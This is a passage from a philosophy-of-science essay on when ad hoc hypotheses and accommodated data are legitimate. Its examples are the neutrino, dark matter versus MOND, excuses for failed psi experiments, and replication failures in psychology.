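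Some philosophers went further and claimed that a result used to build a hypothesis cannot support it at all. Ronald Giere argued that such a result had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets, replacing each one before the next draw, and 620 are black. We conclude that about 62 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. We built this hypothesis from the draws, yet they are excellent evidence for it if we drew at random.

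Mayo explains where Giere's argument goes wrong. A hypothesis built from data will fit them whatever they are, but it doesn't follow that it would fit them whether it is true or false. If far fewer than 62 per cent of the tickets were black, we would almost certainly have drawn a different number of black ones. She contrasts this case with a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. If researchers check 100 unrelated pairs with a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, they should expect about five false alarms. Any hypotheses they then propose to match those five correlations will fit the data, although all of them are false.

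### Prediction as a sign of something else

Even if prediction has no special value in itself, a successful prediction can be evidence that the theorist has a reliable method. Patrick Maher imagines two people who make the same claim about 100 tosses of a coin. One has watched the first 99 tosses, which look random, and adds a guess about the last. The other announced all 100 in advance and has been right about the first 99. Most of us would trust the second person more about the final toss, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has some method that works.

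Marc Lange replied with a variation in which the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust both people about equally, because we can see the pattern ourselves. Advance prediction was useful in Maher's case because it was evidence of a pattern we could not see.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that adjusting a theory to fit known data is a fault only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. A correct prediction is a sign that the theory does not overfit, because a curve that follows the errors in the old data will usually miss new data.

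The spring measurements show why it doesn't matter when a result became known. Suppose someone has all four measurements but uses only the first three to choose a curve. The best straight line predicts 40.3 millimetres for the fourth weight, close to the measured 39. A quadratic curve passes exactly through the first three points but predicts 47. Comparing this prediction with the fourth measurement reveals the overfitting, even though that measurement was already known. Someone who fits all four points and applies Akaike's penalty also guards against overfitting, so there is no reason to distrust the resulting line just because it accommodates the data.

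Critics of giving predictions extra weight object that only the content of the theory and the evidence should matter. If two scientists publish the same theory, and only one of them used a certain result to build it, that result cannot support one copy more than the other. This seems right for a reader who knows all the relevant evidence and can judge how well the theory fits the rest of what we know. Most readers are not in this position and rarely know how many curves a scientist tried to fit to the data before publishing one, so it is reasonable for them to trust a successful prediction more. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that even Maher's account gives no scientifically significant role to the order in which theory and evidence appeared.

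The history of a theory can also count in favour of accommodation. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that scientists who have already proposed a hypothesis have a motive to fake data that confirm it. If the hypothesis was built later to fit the data, nobody can have faked the data to support it. Accommodated data are therefore more likely to be accurate, other things being equal. Dellsén does not deny that prediction has advantages too, and he thinks an ideal scientific community would probably include both researchers who predict and researchers who accommodate. His argument does little to support a theory with many free parameters, though, because such a theory can accommodate honest data as easily as faked data.

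### What scientists think

Historical evidence suggests that scientists have not always given predictions extra weight. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a French Academy prize. The theory implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc, and an experiment confirmed it. According to Worrall, the prize committee paid more attention to Fresnel's explanation of the long-known patterns of light at the edge of a straight obstacle. Physicists had struggled to explain these patterns with the rival theory, that light consists of particles.

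Schindler asked scientists directly, in the same survey that included questions about ad hoc hypotheses. He offered them three answers to the question of what is better evidence for a theory:

| | New phenomena correctly predicted | Both count the same | Known phenomena explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 54.7% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
| Social scientists | 36.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |
| Philosophers of science | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% |

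Schindler suggests that social scientists may value prediction less because reliable predictions are so hard to make in their field, or that they may simply undervalue it. The survey found no consensus in any of the three groups, but it does not show why so many people prefer predictions. The phrase "known phenomena explained by a theory" covers both Einstein's explanation of Mercury's motion and Hall's, so a scientist who distrusts only adjustable theories might still have chosen new predictions.

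## When is it reasonable to posit something nobody has detected?

In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle to save the law of conservation of energy, and nobody detected it for 26 years. Since the 1930s, astronomers have used unseen dark matter to explain why galaxies in clusters move so fast, and nobody has yet detected a particle of it. In both cases the main alternative was to change a law of physics, as it was for Mercury's orbit.

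### The missing energy

In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus turns into a nucleus of another element and emits an electron. The nucleus has a definite energy before and after, so if only an electron comes out, every electron should carry off the same amount of energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found instead that electrons from the same substance had every energy from almost zero up to a maximum.

In 1927, Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested whether the electrons emitted in beta decay all started with the maximum energy and lost some of it inside the radioactive material. They measured the heat from a sample in a container that stopped all the electrons, so any energy lost on the way would have shown up as heat. But the heat per decay, as *Neutrino. History of a unique particle* (2012) recounts, matched only the average energy of the electrons. The rest of the energy had either left the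 apparatus undetected or ceased to exist.

Some spin, a particle's built-in angular momentum, was missing too. *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (Hadjiivanov, 2018) mentions decays in which the nucleus had whole-number spin both before and after, although the electron it emitted has spin 1/2.

Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in individual beta decays and keep it only as an average over many. He had made a similar proposal about light in 1924, and it had failed. According to *Construction and Analysis of a Many-Body Neutrino model* (2009), Pauli asked him, "Do you intend to mistreat the poor energy law further?" Pauli also pointed out that beta decay leaves the total electric charge unchanged, and he saw no reason why charge should be more fundamental than energy.

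Pauli suggested in a letter to a physics meeting in December 1930 that the nucleus emits a second particle along with the electron. It would be light and neutral, have a spin of 1/2, and pass easily through matter. The two particles would share the energy differently each time, but their total would always be the same. Pauli called this a "desperate remedy", and *Majorana, the Neutron, and the Neutrino* (2017) reports that he thought it too speculative to publish. An audience in California was sceptical in 1931, but Enrico Fermi liked the idea when Pauli discussed it in Rome that autumn. The particle became known as the neutrino.

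Pauli also wanted his particle to explain the puzzling properties of nitrogen and lithium nuclei, because he thought it was a permanent part of the nucleus. He was wrong. The neutron, a much heavier particle that Chadwick discovered in 1932, explained those properties.

### What supported the neutrino before 1956

Fermi published a theory of beta decay in 1933 and 1934. He proposed that the electron and the neutrino are created at the moment of decay, rather than being in the nucleus beforehand. From this he could calculate how many electrons should have each energy, and how the numbers near the maximum energy depend on the neutrino's mass. Physicists could now check the neutrino hypothesis against the whole range of electron energies, instead of just using it to balance the total energy.

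Electrons from beta decay have a maximum energy, which was evidence for the neutrino. If a neutrino carries away the energy the electron does not, no electron can have more than the energy the nucleus releases. Bohr's proposal that energy is not conserved in each decay gave no reason for such a limit, because a decay that can lose energy might also gain some. By 1936 he had accepted the neutrino.

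The best support for the neutrino came from a different process, in which a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays into an electron. By the late 1940s, as Hadjiivanov describes, the energies of these electrons suggested that each decay produced three particles, two of them unseen. The muon's lifetime also fitted an interaction of the same strength as in beta decay. Pauli could not have designed the neutrino to explain these results, since he proposed it in 1930 and physicists discovered the muon in 1936.

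Some physicists still hesitated to accept the neutrino. *Neutrinos and Particle Physics Models* (2019) quotes one who wrote that not everyone would claim to believe in it, but that almost everyone used it as "an aid in thinking about the beta-decay process".

The theory also explained why nobody had seen a neutrino. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used the lifetimes of radioactive nuclei to estimate the neutrino's cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to it. *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) gives their result as less than 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres. A typical neutrino would therefore cross more than a thousand light years of water before hitting anything, so twenty years without a detection were no evidence against the neutrino.

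A nuclear reactor emits so many neutrinos (strictly, antineutrinos) that a few should interact even in a modest detector. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected them in 1956 at the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina. If a sensitive enough search had found nothing, that would have been a serious problem for Fermi's theory. Physicists could not have explained this by assuming a weaker interaction, because the same interaction determines how fast nuclei decay.

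### The evidence for dark matter

In 1933 the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky estimated the mass of the Coma cluster, a group of hundreds of galaxies. *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology* (Beyne and Marinoni, 2026) goes through his figures. He assumed 800 galaxies, each with the mass of a billion suns, within a radius of a million light years. In a stable cluster of that mass and size, the galaxies should move at about 80 kilometres a second, but he found speeds of about 1,000.

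The mass needed to hold a cluster together grows with the square of the speed. Astronomers measure only motion towards or away from us, which on average accounts for a third of the squared speed. The cluster therefore needs about 470 times its visible mass, or 3 × (1,000/80)². Zwicky wrote that the cluster's density must be at least 400 times greater than the density calculated from its luminous matter. The modern ratio is much lower, partly because X-ray telescopes have found a lot of hot gas between the galaxies, but most of the mass is still unaccounted for.

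Spiral galaxies have a similar problem. Most of their light comes from near the centre. If the mass were there too, the speed v of a star at distance r would follow from Newton's law as

v² = GM/r

where M is the mass inside the star's orbit and G is the constant of gravity. A star four times as far out should then move half as fast. In fact the speeds level off and stay roughly constant far beyond most of the visible stars. If Newton's law is right, M must keep growing with distance, so the galaxy must sit in a large halo of unseen matter.

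Colliding galaxy clusters show where the unseen mass is. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other. Their hot gas, which makes up most of their ordinary matter, collided and slowed down, while their galaxies mostly missed one another and kept moving. Astronomers can map the mass from how its gravity bends the light of more distant galaxies, and most of it is with the clusters' galaxies rather than the gas. We should expect this if most of the mass consists of something that hardly collides with anything.

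The most precise evidence for dark matter comes from the cosmic microwave background, light that has been travelling since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Sound waves in the hot gas of that time left slightly warmer and cooler patches in this light. A graph of temperature variation against patch size has a series of peaks. With ordinary matter alone, each peak should be lower than the one before, because the waves were dying away, but the third peak is about as high as the second. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, explain that dark matter would raise the third peak, because light pressure does not push dark matter apart and its gravity keeps pulling the gas in.

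Cosmologists can also calculate the total amount of matter from each kind of observation separately. Duerr and Wolf cite a list of 13 ways to do this, and the results largely agree. On current estimates, about 85 per cent of all matter is dark.

### Changing the law instead

In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed that there is no missing mass in galaxies and that Newton's law fails when gravity is very weak. His theory is called MOND, for modified Newtonian dynamics. The change sets in below an acceleration, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, roughly an eighty-billionth of the acceleration of a falling apple. Far below this threshold, the true acceleration is

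a = √(a_N × a₀)

where a_N is the acceleration that Newton's law would give. For a star circling a mass M, a_N is GM/r² and the acceleration is v²/r. Substituting these gives

v⁴ = GMa₀

The distance cancels out, so the speed is the same however far out the star is. Stars in the outer parts of a galaxy with a visible mass of 100 billion suns should move at about 200 kilometres a second, and those in a galaxy with a sixteenth of that mass should move at half that speed.

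Milgrom designed the theory to make the speeds level off, so this result gives it little support. But he did not design it around individual galaxies, and the relation between mass and speed holds very well across them. MOND also implies that each bump or dip in a galaxy's visible matter has a matching feature in its speeds. Astronomers see this even in faint galaxies. On the dark-matter account, these galaxies should consist mostly of dark matter, so their visible matter should have little effect on the speeds. *The many tensions with dark-matter based models* (2023) stresses that MOND correctly predicted several such regularities before the data existed.

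MOND does much worse outside galaxies. It reduces the missing mass in clusters but does not eliminate it, so its supporters have had to add unseen matter, such as heavy neutrinos. The original theory also cannot account for the bending of light or the history of the universe, because it modifies Newton's theory of gravity rather than Einstein's.

Jacob Bekenstein published a relativistic version of modified Newtonian dynamics, called TeVeS, in 2004. It could not reproduce the full set of peaks in the microwave background without dark matter, and it implied that gravitational waves and light travel at different speeds. In 2017 astronomers detected both from the same collision of two neutron stars, and the speeds agreed to within one part in 10¹⁵. In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a version that has the right speed for gravitational waves and fits the microwave background.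 But the fit depends on an adjustable function, which they chose so that one of the theory's new fields would behave like dark matter in the early universe.

### Which side is ad hoc?

Supporters of dark matter and supporters of MOND each call the other theory ad hoc. Merritt, who defends MOND, objects that astronomers added dark matter purely in response to observations they had not expected. Milgrom has compared dark matter to the ether. Critics of MOND reply that Milgrom built his formula to fit the rotation of galaxies and that it explains little else.

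Duerr and Wolf try to settle the matter with Schindler's account, on which a hypothesis is ad hoc if accepted theories give no good reason to believe it. They conclude that MOND is severely ad hoc. In its original form it violates conservation of momentum, so an isolated group of stars could start accelerating by itself. Accepted physics gives no reason for the acceleration threshold a₀, or for the adjustable function that connects MOND to Newton's law at higher accelerations. The relativistic versions add further fields and functions, mostly to avoid conflicts with observation.

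Duerr and Wolf argue that general relativity, by contrast, leaves open what kinds of matter exist, so adding a new kind does not alter the theory. If general relativity is true, the observations imply unseen matter. They do count it heavily against dark matter that no known particle could be it. They see this as less serious because physicists had proposed some of the candidate particles for other reasons. For example, physicists developed supersymmetry to solve problems in particle physics, and the theory happens to include a suitable particle.

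MOND's defenders can answer parts of this. Bekenstein and Milgrom published a version in 1984 that conserves momentum. Merritt argues that the 2021 theory is no more contrived than standard cosmology, whose assumptions cosmologists have also changed to fit the data. When astronomers first measured the microwave background in detail, a model without dark matter gave the right ratio between the first two peaks, and the standard model did not. Cosmologists then raised their estimate of ordinary matter. Duerr and Wolf reply that other measurements of ordinary matter later moved towards the new figure, and that the model without dark matter got the third peak wrong. This is a good reply, since the revised estimate gained independent support.

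Duerr and Wolf are less convincing about galaxies. Cosmologists can usually fit a galaxy's speeds by choosing a suitable dark matter halo, but because they can adjust the halo for each galaxy, a good fit supports dark matter less than it supports MOND, which uses a single constant. Duerr and Wolf concede that some assumptions about halos may be what Popper called conventionalist stratagems. They expect better simulations of gas and exploding stars to explain the regularities. They may be right, but this is still largely a hope.

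I agree with Duerr and Wolf that dark matter is the better supported hypothesis, but I think its coherence with accepted theory is a weak reason to favor it. They admit that nobody has tested general relativity thoroughly at the low accelerations in question, so relying on it there partly assumes what MOND denies. The agreement between so many separate estimates of the amount of matter is a much stronger reason. If the law of gravity were wrong and there were no dark matter, it would be surprising if clusters, bent light and the microwave background all gave roughly the same figure. Even Robert Sanders, an astronomer who supports MOND, accepts that the cosmological evidence for dark matter is strong.

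### Counting connections

Beyne and Marinoni argue that even Zwicky's dark matter of 1933 was not ad hoc. Astronomers were already using the term, and some had estimated how much of it our own galaxy contained. The usual story leaves this out and says that Zwicky invented dark matter to save Newton's theory when he found galaxies moving too fast. In 1932 Einstein and Willem de Sitter proposed a simple model of the expanding universe that needed about a thousand times more matter than Edwin Hubble had estimated from visible galaxies. Zwicky cited their model and thought it quite possible that dark matter made up the difference. De Sitter's own estimates implied a ratio of total to visible matter of about 385, close to the 400 that Zwicky found in the Coma cluster.

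Beyne and Marinoni propose grading hypotheses by how many phenomena they connect at a given time. An ad hoc hypothesis, the lowest grade, serves a single purpose. A "coherent" hypothesis connects several theories or observations, and a "cornerstone" supports a whole field. They call Pauli's neutrino ad hoc but place it above the lowest grade, because it turned out to take part in many other processes. They grade Zwicky's dark matter as coherent but do not extend this verdict to the modern hypothesis that dark matter is a new kind of particle.

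An advantage of the scale is that a hypothesis can move up it as evidence comes in, as the neutrino did between 1930 and 1949. But connections to mistaken ideas give a hypothesis little support. Zwicky also linked dark matter to his theory that cosmic rays come from matter between the galaxies, which he abandoned a year later. By 1957 he had also concluded that the data did not fit the Einstein-de Sitter model. A hypothesis can also connect many facts because it is compatible with anything, as the creationist's appeal to God's wishes is. The scale would work better if it counted only phenomena that would have been surprising without the hypothesis.

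On that count, the modern case for dark matter is stronger than Zwicky's. The microwave background and the Bullet Cluster would both be surprising without dark matter, and Zwicky knew of neither.

### Four decades of searching

All this evidence comes from gravity, and it leaves open whether dark matter interacts with ordinary matter in any other way. Since the 1980s, physicists have looked mainly for WIMPs, or weakly interacting massive particles, which should occasionally hit an atomic nucleus and make it recoil. Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026) review the results in *Hunting dark matter* and find no conclusive detection. For more than twenty years, an Italian experiment, DAMA/LIBRA, has reported a signal that varies with the seasons, but on the usual assumptions other sensitive experiments should have seen it too, and they have not.

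The most sensitive detector is LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), which holds 10 tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. In a result published in 2025, the LZ team found no sign of WIMPs in data equivalent to watching 4.2 tonnes of xenon for a year. For a particle of 40 GeV, about 43 times the mass of a proton, this rules out cross-sections above 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres. This limit is less than a four-thousandth of the one Bethe and Peierls set for the neutrino.

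On 1 September 2026 the LZ team announced one collision that it could not easily explain by known causes. In SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), the team's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, says, "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter." The astronomer Stacy McGaugh, who supports MOND, wrote in his blog post *You have one (1) dark matter particle detection* (2026) that the technology was amazing but the results "not so much".

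The recoil had an energy of about 248 keV (a keV is a millionth of a GeV). *A possible interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN recoil event in the 2HD+a scenario* (2026) explains that ordinary WIMPs should mostly cause much weaker recoils, so they are not a natural explanation. The reference lists of *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026), *A Narrow Neutrino Window for the LZ Event* (2026) and *LUX-ZEPLIN's Stairway to Heaνen* (2026) together include about thirty papers on this one event, all from the same month. Those papers propose other explanations, including particles that gain or lose mass in the collision, particles that cosmic rays have sped up, and disappearing neutrons. With so many models available, fitting a single event is little evidence for any of them. LZ is still running, and more collisions could rule most of them out.

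### How models escape a search

Physicists can just as easily adjust models to fit a failure to find anything. One way is to suppose that a dark matter particle must turn into a slightly heavier one when it hits a nucleus. The collision must supply the energy for the extra mass. The fastest particles bound to our galaxy reach us at about 800 kilometres a second, and at that speed a particle of 1,000 GeV has just under 400 keV available when it hits a xenon nucleus. If the extra mass is greater than this, the detector will record no such collisions, however strong the interaction. *Inelastic Self-interacting Dark Matter and LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV Event* (2026) shows how an interaction strength that LZ had excluded becomes possible again if the mass difference is large enough.

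*Return of the CHAMPs* (2026) gives another example, in which dark matter has a tiny electric charge proportional to q⁻ᴺ. If q is 3, the LZ results require N to be at least about 24. The chance of a collision is proportional to the square of the charge, so if detectors became ten thousand times more sensitive and still found nothing, the charge would have to be a hundred times smaller, and raising N by 5 would be enough to achieve that.

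These models could be right, and physicists have reasons other than the failed searches for considering some of them. But the models don't determine in advance how sensitive a search has to be, as the lifetimes of nuclei did for the neutrino.

### What a failed search should do to belief

Suppose a physicist is 90 per cent confident that dark matter exists. She thinks that, if it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain experiment will detect it. The experiment finds nothing. If there is no dark matter, this was certain to happen, so her new confidence should be

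(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

Her confidence that dark matter exists falls by only four percentage points, because the experiment could not have detected most of the kinds she thought possible. Her probability for the kinds it could have detected falls from 27 per cent to zero. A failed search can therefore count strongly against a particular model, and against the theory that led people to expect it, while hardly affecting the general claim that dark matter exists.

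But small losses add up. If ten experiments in a row each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting whatever kinds of dark matter were left, her confidence would fall to about 20 per cent. How low it can go depends on the probability she gave at the start to dark matter interacting only through gravity, because no particle detector could find that kind. If she gave it 25 per cent, ruling out every other kind would still leave her 69 per cent confident.

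A physicist would be wrong to decide after each failed search that she had expected dark matter to be out of reach all along. If she was 30 per cent confident that a search would detect it, she has to become somewhat less confident in the theory when the search fails. Otherwise, she could not count a detection in the theory's favour either.

A failed search raises the probability of every hypothesis that predicted the failure by the same factor, so the lost confidence does not all go to MOND. In the physicist's case, everything the experiment could not have detected becomes about 1.37 times as probable as before. This includes MOND, but also axions (very light particles that physicists look for with other instruments) and black holes left over from the early universe. To gain on these, MOND has to explain something they do not. It arguably does so with the rotation of galaxies, but it still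 has to account for galaxy clusters and the cosmic microwave background.

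## When do repeated excuses discredit a theory?

A physicist who loses a little confidence after each failed search for dark matter will have lost a lot after ten. Believers in some other theories lose none, because they have an excuse that fits every failure. Any one excuse might be true, so the fault is easier to see by looking at how people use excuses over many results.

*The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry 2013) takes its examples from pseudoscience, where few philosophers doubt that something has gone wrong. Parapsychologists study "psi", a supposed ability to read minds, see the future or move objects by thought. When an experiment finds no psi, some of them suggest that sceptical observers suppressed it, and one author named the suppressing force "catapsi". J. B. Rhine, a founder of the field, remarked that precautions against cheating may hamper a psychic's performance. Others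 have proposed that mistakes in an experiment stimulate psi, which would explain why badly run experiments get better results. Boudry points out that we should expect the same pattern of results anyway if the positive ones came from deception and error.

Boudry's basic objection is that these excuses explain away failures without predicting or explaining anything else. He adds two signs of worse trouble. First, nothing limits when people may use the excuse. In his example, an astrologer's prediction from a client's birth date fails, and she then says that the position of the stars at conception was what mattered. Hardly anyone knows when they were conceived, so she can say this after any failure. Second, people forget the excuse when things go well. If the prediction comes true, the astrologer takes the credit and doesn't mention conception, although it should matter just as much.

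An astrologer who excuses her failed predictions and then ignores them can make evidence against astrology look like evidence for it. Suppose she makes 20 yes-or-no predictions and gets 10 right, as someone guessing would on average. She believes that the birth date settles the outcome except in a tenth of cases, where conception interferes and the outcome is a matter of chance. If she is right, each prediction has a 95 per cent chance of coming true. A success then favours astrology over guessing by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1, and a failure favours guessing by 0.5/0.05, or 10 to 1. Together, the 20 results favour guessing by about 16 million to 1. But if she blames conception for all ten failures and ignores them, the ten successes seem to favour astrology by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. If she supposed instead that conception always interferes, the failures would not count against astrology, but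 her predictions would be no better than guesses and the successes would not support it either.

Some theories include a ready excuse for their failures. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard found this in the magic of the Azande, a people of central Africa. They believe a ritual works only if people perform it correctly, but they judge whether people did so partly by whether it worked. They therefore conclude from a failure that someone made a mistake, never that magic is ineffective. A biologist who sees something odd under a microscope may also suspect a mistake, but she can check how she prepared the slide without relying on the result.

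### Do sceptics suppress psi?

Researchers can test whether a sceptic's presence makes a difference. Experimenters' expectations affect results in ordinary psychology, so the idea isn't absurd. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, a paper on psi, cites a review of 464 studies of such effects. Researchers usually attribute these effects to ordinary causes, such as an experimenter's warmer manner towards some participants.

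Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believes there is evidence for psychic ability, had each studied whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them. Schlitz got positive results and Wiseman did not. *Experimenter effects and the remote detection of staring* (1997) reports an experiment they then ran together, using the same place, equipment and procedures, and drawing participants from the same pool. The experimenter, in a separate room, watched the participant over closed-circuit television some of the time, while a device recorded the electrical activity of the participant's skin throughout. Schlitz's participants showed significantly more activity when she was staring than when she was not, while Wiseman's showed no difference.

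*Of two minds* (2006), by Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, reports that a second joint study also produced a significant result for Schlitz and none for Wiseman. We would expect this if sceptics suppress psi, but also if the two experimenters treated their participants differently. The team designed a third study to find out which explanation was right. *Richard Wiseman*, an article in the Psi Encyclopedia, which is published by a society for psychical research, reports that none of the third study's measures gave a significant result. The difference between the two experimenters had not reappeared, so there was nothing left to explain. A believer could reply that psi fades as testing goes on, which parapsychologists call the "decline effect", but that is another excuse with no clear limits.

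*Beyond the Coin Toss* (Baptista and Derakhshani, 2014) defends parapsychologists against Wiseman's charge that they explain away null results. It does so partly by comparing the replication rates of psi experiments and mainstream ones, though replication rates in mainstream psychology are not high.

### Failed replications in psychology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported attempts to repeat 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. A defender of an original finding can blame the auxiliary assumption that the replication matched the original study in every way that matters. For example, *Are we truly special and unique?* reported a failure to reproduce, in Spain, an American finding about the effects of reminding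 people of death. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might fear death less than Americans do.

Some psychological effects clearly depend on the setting. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can't Prove Anything* quotes an example from the psychologist Jay Van Bavel. An advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace might reassure African Americans in one decade and threaten them in another, whereas people's perception of abstract shapes should vary much less. In 2016 Van Bavel and three colleagues had psychologists rate how sensitive each of the 100 studies was to its context. The more sensitive studies replicated less often, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the ratings accounted for about 5 per cent (0.23 squared) of the variation in replication success.

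Even that link may reflect a difference between fields, according to Inbar in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*. Of the 100 studies, 57 were in social and personality psychology and 43 in cognitive psychology, which deals with processes such as memory and perception. The social studies were rated much more sensitive to context, and only 28 per cent of them replicated, against 53 per cent of the cognitive ones. Within each field the link almost vanished, with correlations of −0.08 among the social studies and −0.04 among the cognitive ones.

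Van Bavel's team had found that the link was no stronger in one field than in the other. Inbar replies that this doesn't show a link within either field, since it could be equally absent from both. Similarly, bearded people are taller on average because most of them are men, but beards and height could still be unrelated among men and among women.

Inbar's result doesn't show that context is unimportant. With so few studies in each field, a true correlation of −0.23 could easily have produced correlations as weak as his. He also accepts that cognitive studies may replicate better because they depend less on context. But the fields differ in other ways. Cognitive psychologists more often test the same people under every condition, which removes much of the random variation between groups. *Eleven years of student replication projects* found that this design and a large original effect were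 the strongest predictors of successful replication.

Projects that run one experiment in many places provide a better test. The *Many Labs 2* team repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, testing each finding in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the findings held up by the usual standard. The median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the repeats.

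If unnoticed local conditions explained the failures, the failed effects should have been strong in some places and absent in others. The team found little sign of this. Only one of the effects that were near zero on average varied significantly between samples. Most of the variation was among the largest effects, and even there it was usually slight. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between people from rich Western countries and people from elsewhere. *Kinds of Replication* cites an analysis of 68 effects from projects of this kind, which found that most of the effects varied little or not at all in size.

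Suppose an effect averages zero, and its true size varies between places with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the sizes follow a bell-shaped curve, about 95 per cent of places have an effect between −0.2 and 0.2. A place where the effect reached 0.6 would be six standard deviations from the average, so the excuse would require the original researchers to have worked in such a place by extraordinary luck.

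A defender could still say that all the samples lacked some condition present in the original study. Perhaps the effect existed in the 1980s and has since disappeared. Many Labs 2 can't rule this out, but the defender needs a specific reason to think the date matters.

Another defence is that the people repeating the study did it badly. The Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020) describes a test of this defence, Many Labs 5, which took ten studies from the 2015 project whose original researchers had voiced reservations about the replication method. The team revised the methods on expert advice and ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old methods and 0.05 with the new ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Hans IJzerman, one of the team, cautioned that these studies had already failed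 to replicate once, so perhaps no advice could have improved them.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education, usually with samples large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 in the replications. The study did not measure variation between settings, but Tyner and colleagues list unnoticed differences among the possible reasons for failure, along with small original samples and journals' preference for significant results. Journals with this preference will publish many studies in which luck exaggerated the effect, and those effects should shrink even if the study is repeated under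 identical conditions.

Defenders of the original findings could give a separate local reason for each failed replication, but they would then need dozens of unrelated assumptions, and the chance that all of them are true falls with each one added. They could instead claim that psychological effects in general depend heavily on the setting, but then the effects in Many Labs 2 should have varied much more from place to place than they did.

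### Naming the condition in advance

Blaming an unnoticed condition for a failed prediction is respectable when researchers name the condition before collecting new data, say what difference it should make, and then vary it. Some psychologists did this after a replication project failed to reproduce a well-known finding that the quality of a persuasive argument matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Two of the original researchers pointed to possible faults in the project's method. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then tested whether some of these faults mattered by comparing the project's method with one they thought better. The effect appeared only with their method.

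Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, praised this as a model of scientific criticism, although Ebersole had led the failed replication. They repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The persuasion effect appeared with the improved method, but was much smaller than Luttrell's team had found. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, though it may exist and be too small for the study to detect. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the improved method. Luttrell's team had proposed a hypothesis that others could check, and it was worth proposing even though the check only partly supported it.

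It would be wrong to dismiss every appeal to conditions or methods, because small details of a study can affect its result. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes a planned series of replications in which minor changes to the materials altered the strength of an effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, show how easily ordinary choices about design and analysis can produce a false failure. Some researchers still support the context explanation. Agee, Fourtassi and Monfils (2025), in *Social context as a source of variability in the psychological sciences*, suggest that results in both humans and animals may depend on the companions the subjects live with, which researchers rarely take into account. They have at least named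 a condition that others can record and vary.

### Meehl's rule

Researchers can't test every possible excuse, so they need a way to decide which theories are worth defending. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) proposed that it is rational to defend a theory by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions only if the theory already has "money in the bank". He meant a record of predictions that came true, or nearly true, and that would have been very surprising if the theory were false. The theory must also not belong to what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

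Meehl's example is a theory of the weather. If the theory predicts that it will rain some time in April, and it does, the theory gains almost no credibility. It gains much more if it correctly predicts which five days will have rain, and more still if it also correctly predicts the amount on each day.

Meehl thought that most theories in psychology had earned little credit, because they predict only that two things go together or that one group will score higher than another. Almost everything in psychology is correlated with almost everything else, which he called the "crud factor". When researchers gave a personality questionnaire to thousands of people, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of its 550 items. In a large enough study, a false theory that predicts only the direction of a difference therefore has about an even chance of success.

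Suppose a theory has a probability of 10 per cent, and that if it is false, a certain correlation is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If the theory predicts only that the correlation is positive, a correct prediction doubles its odds and raises its probability to 18 per cent. If it predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3, which is a tenth of the range, a correct prediction multiplies its odds by ten and raises its probability to 53 per cent. Meehl would also give the second theory some credit for a near miss, such as 0.4.

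By this rule, Newton's theory deserved a defence when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, because astronomers had used the theory to make many precise predictions that came true. A psychological effect known from one small study deserves a much weaker defence. The original studies that Many Labs 5 re-examined had a median of 76 participants.

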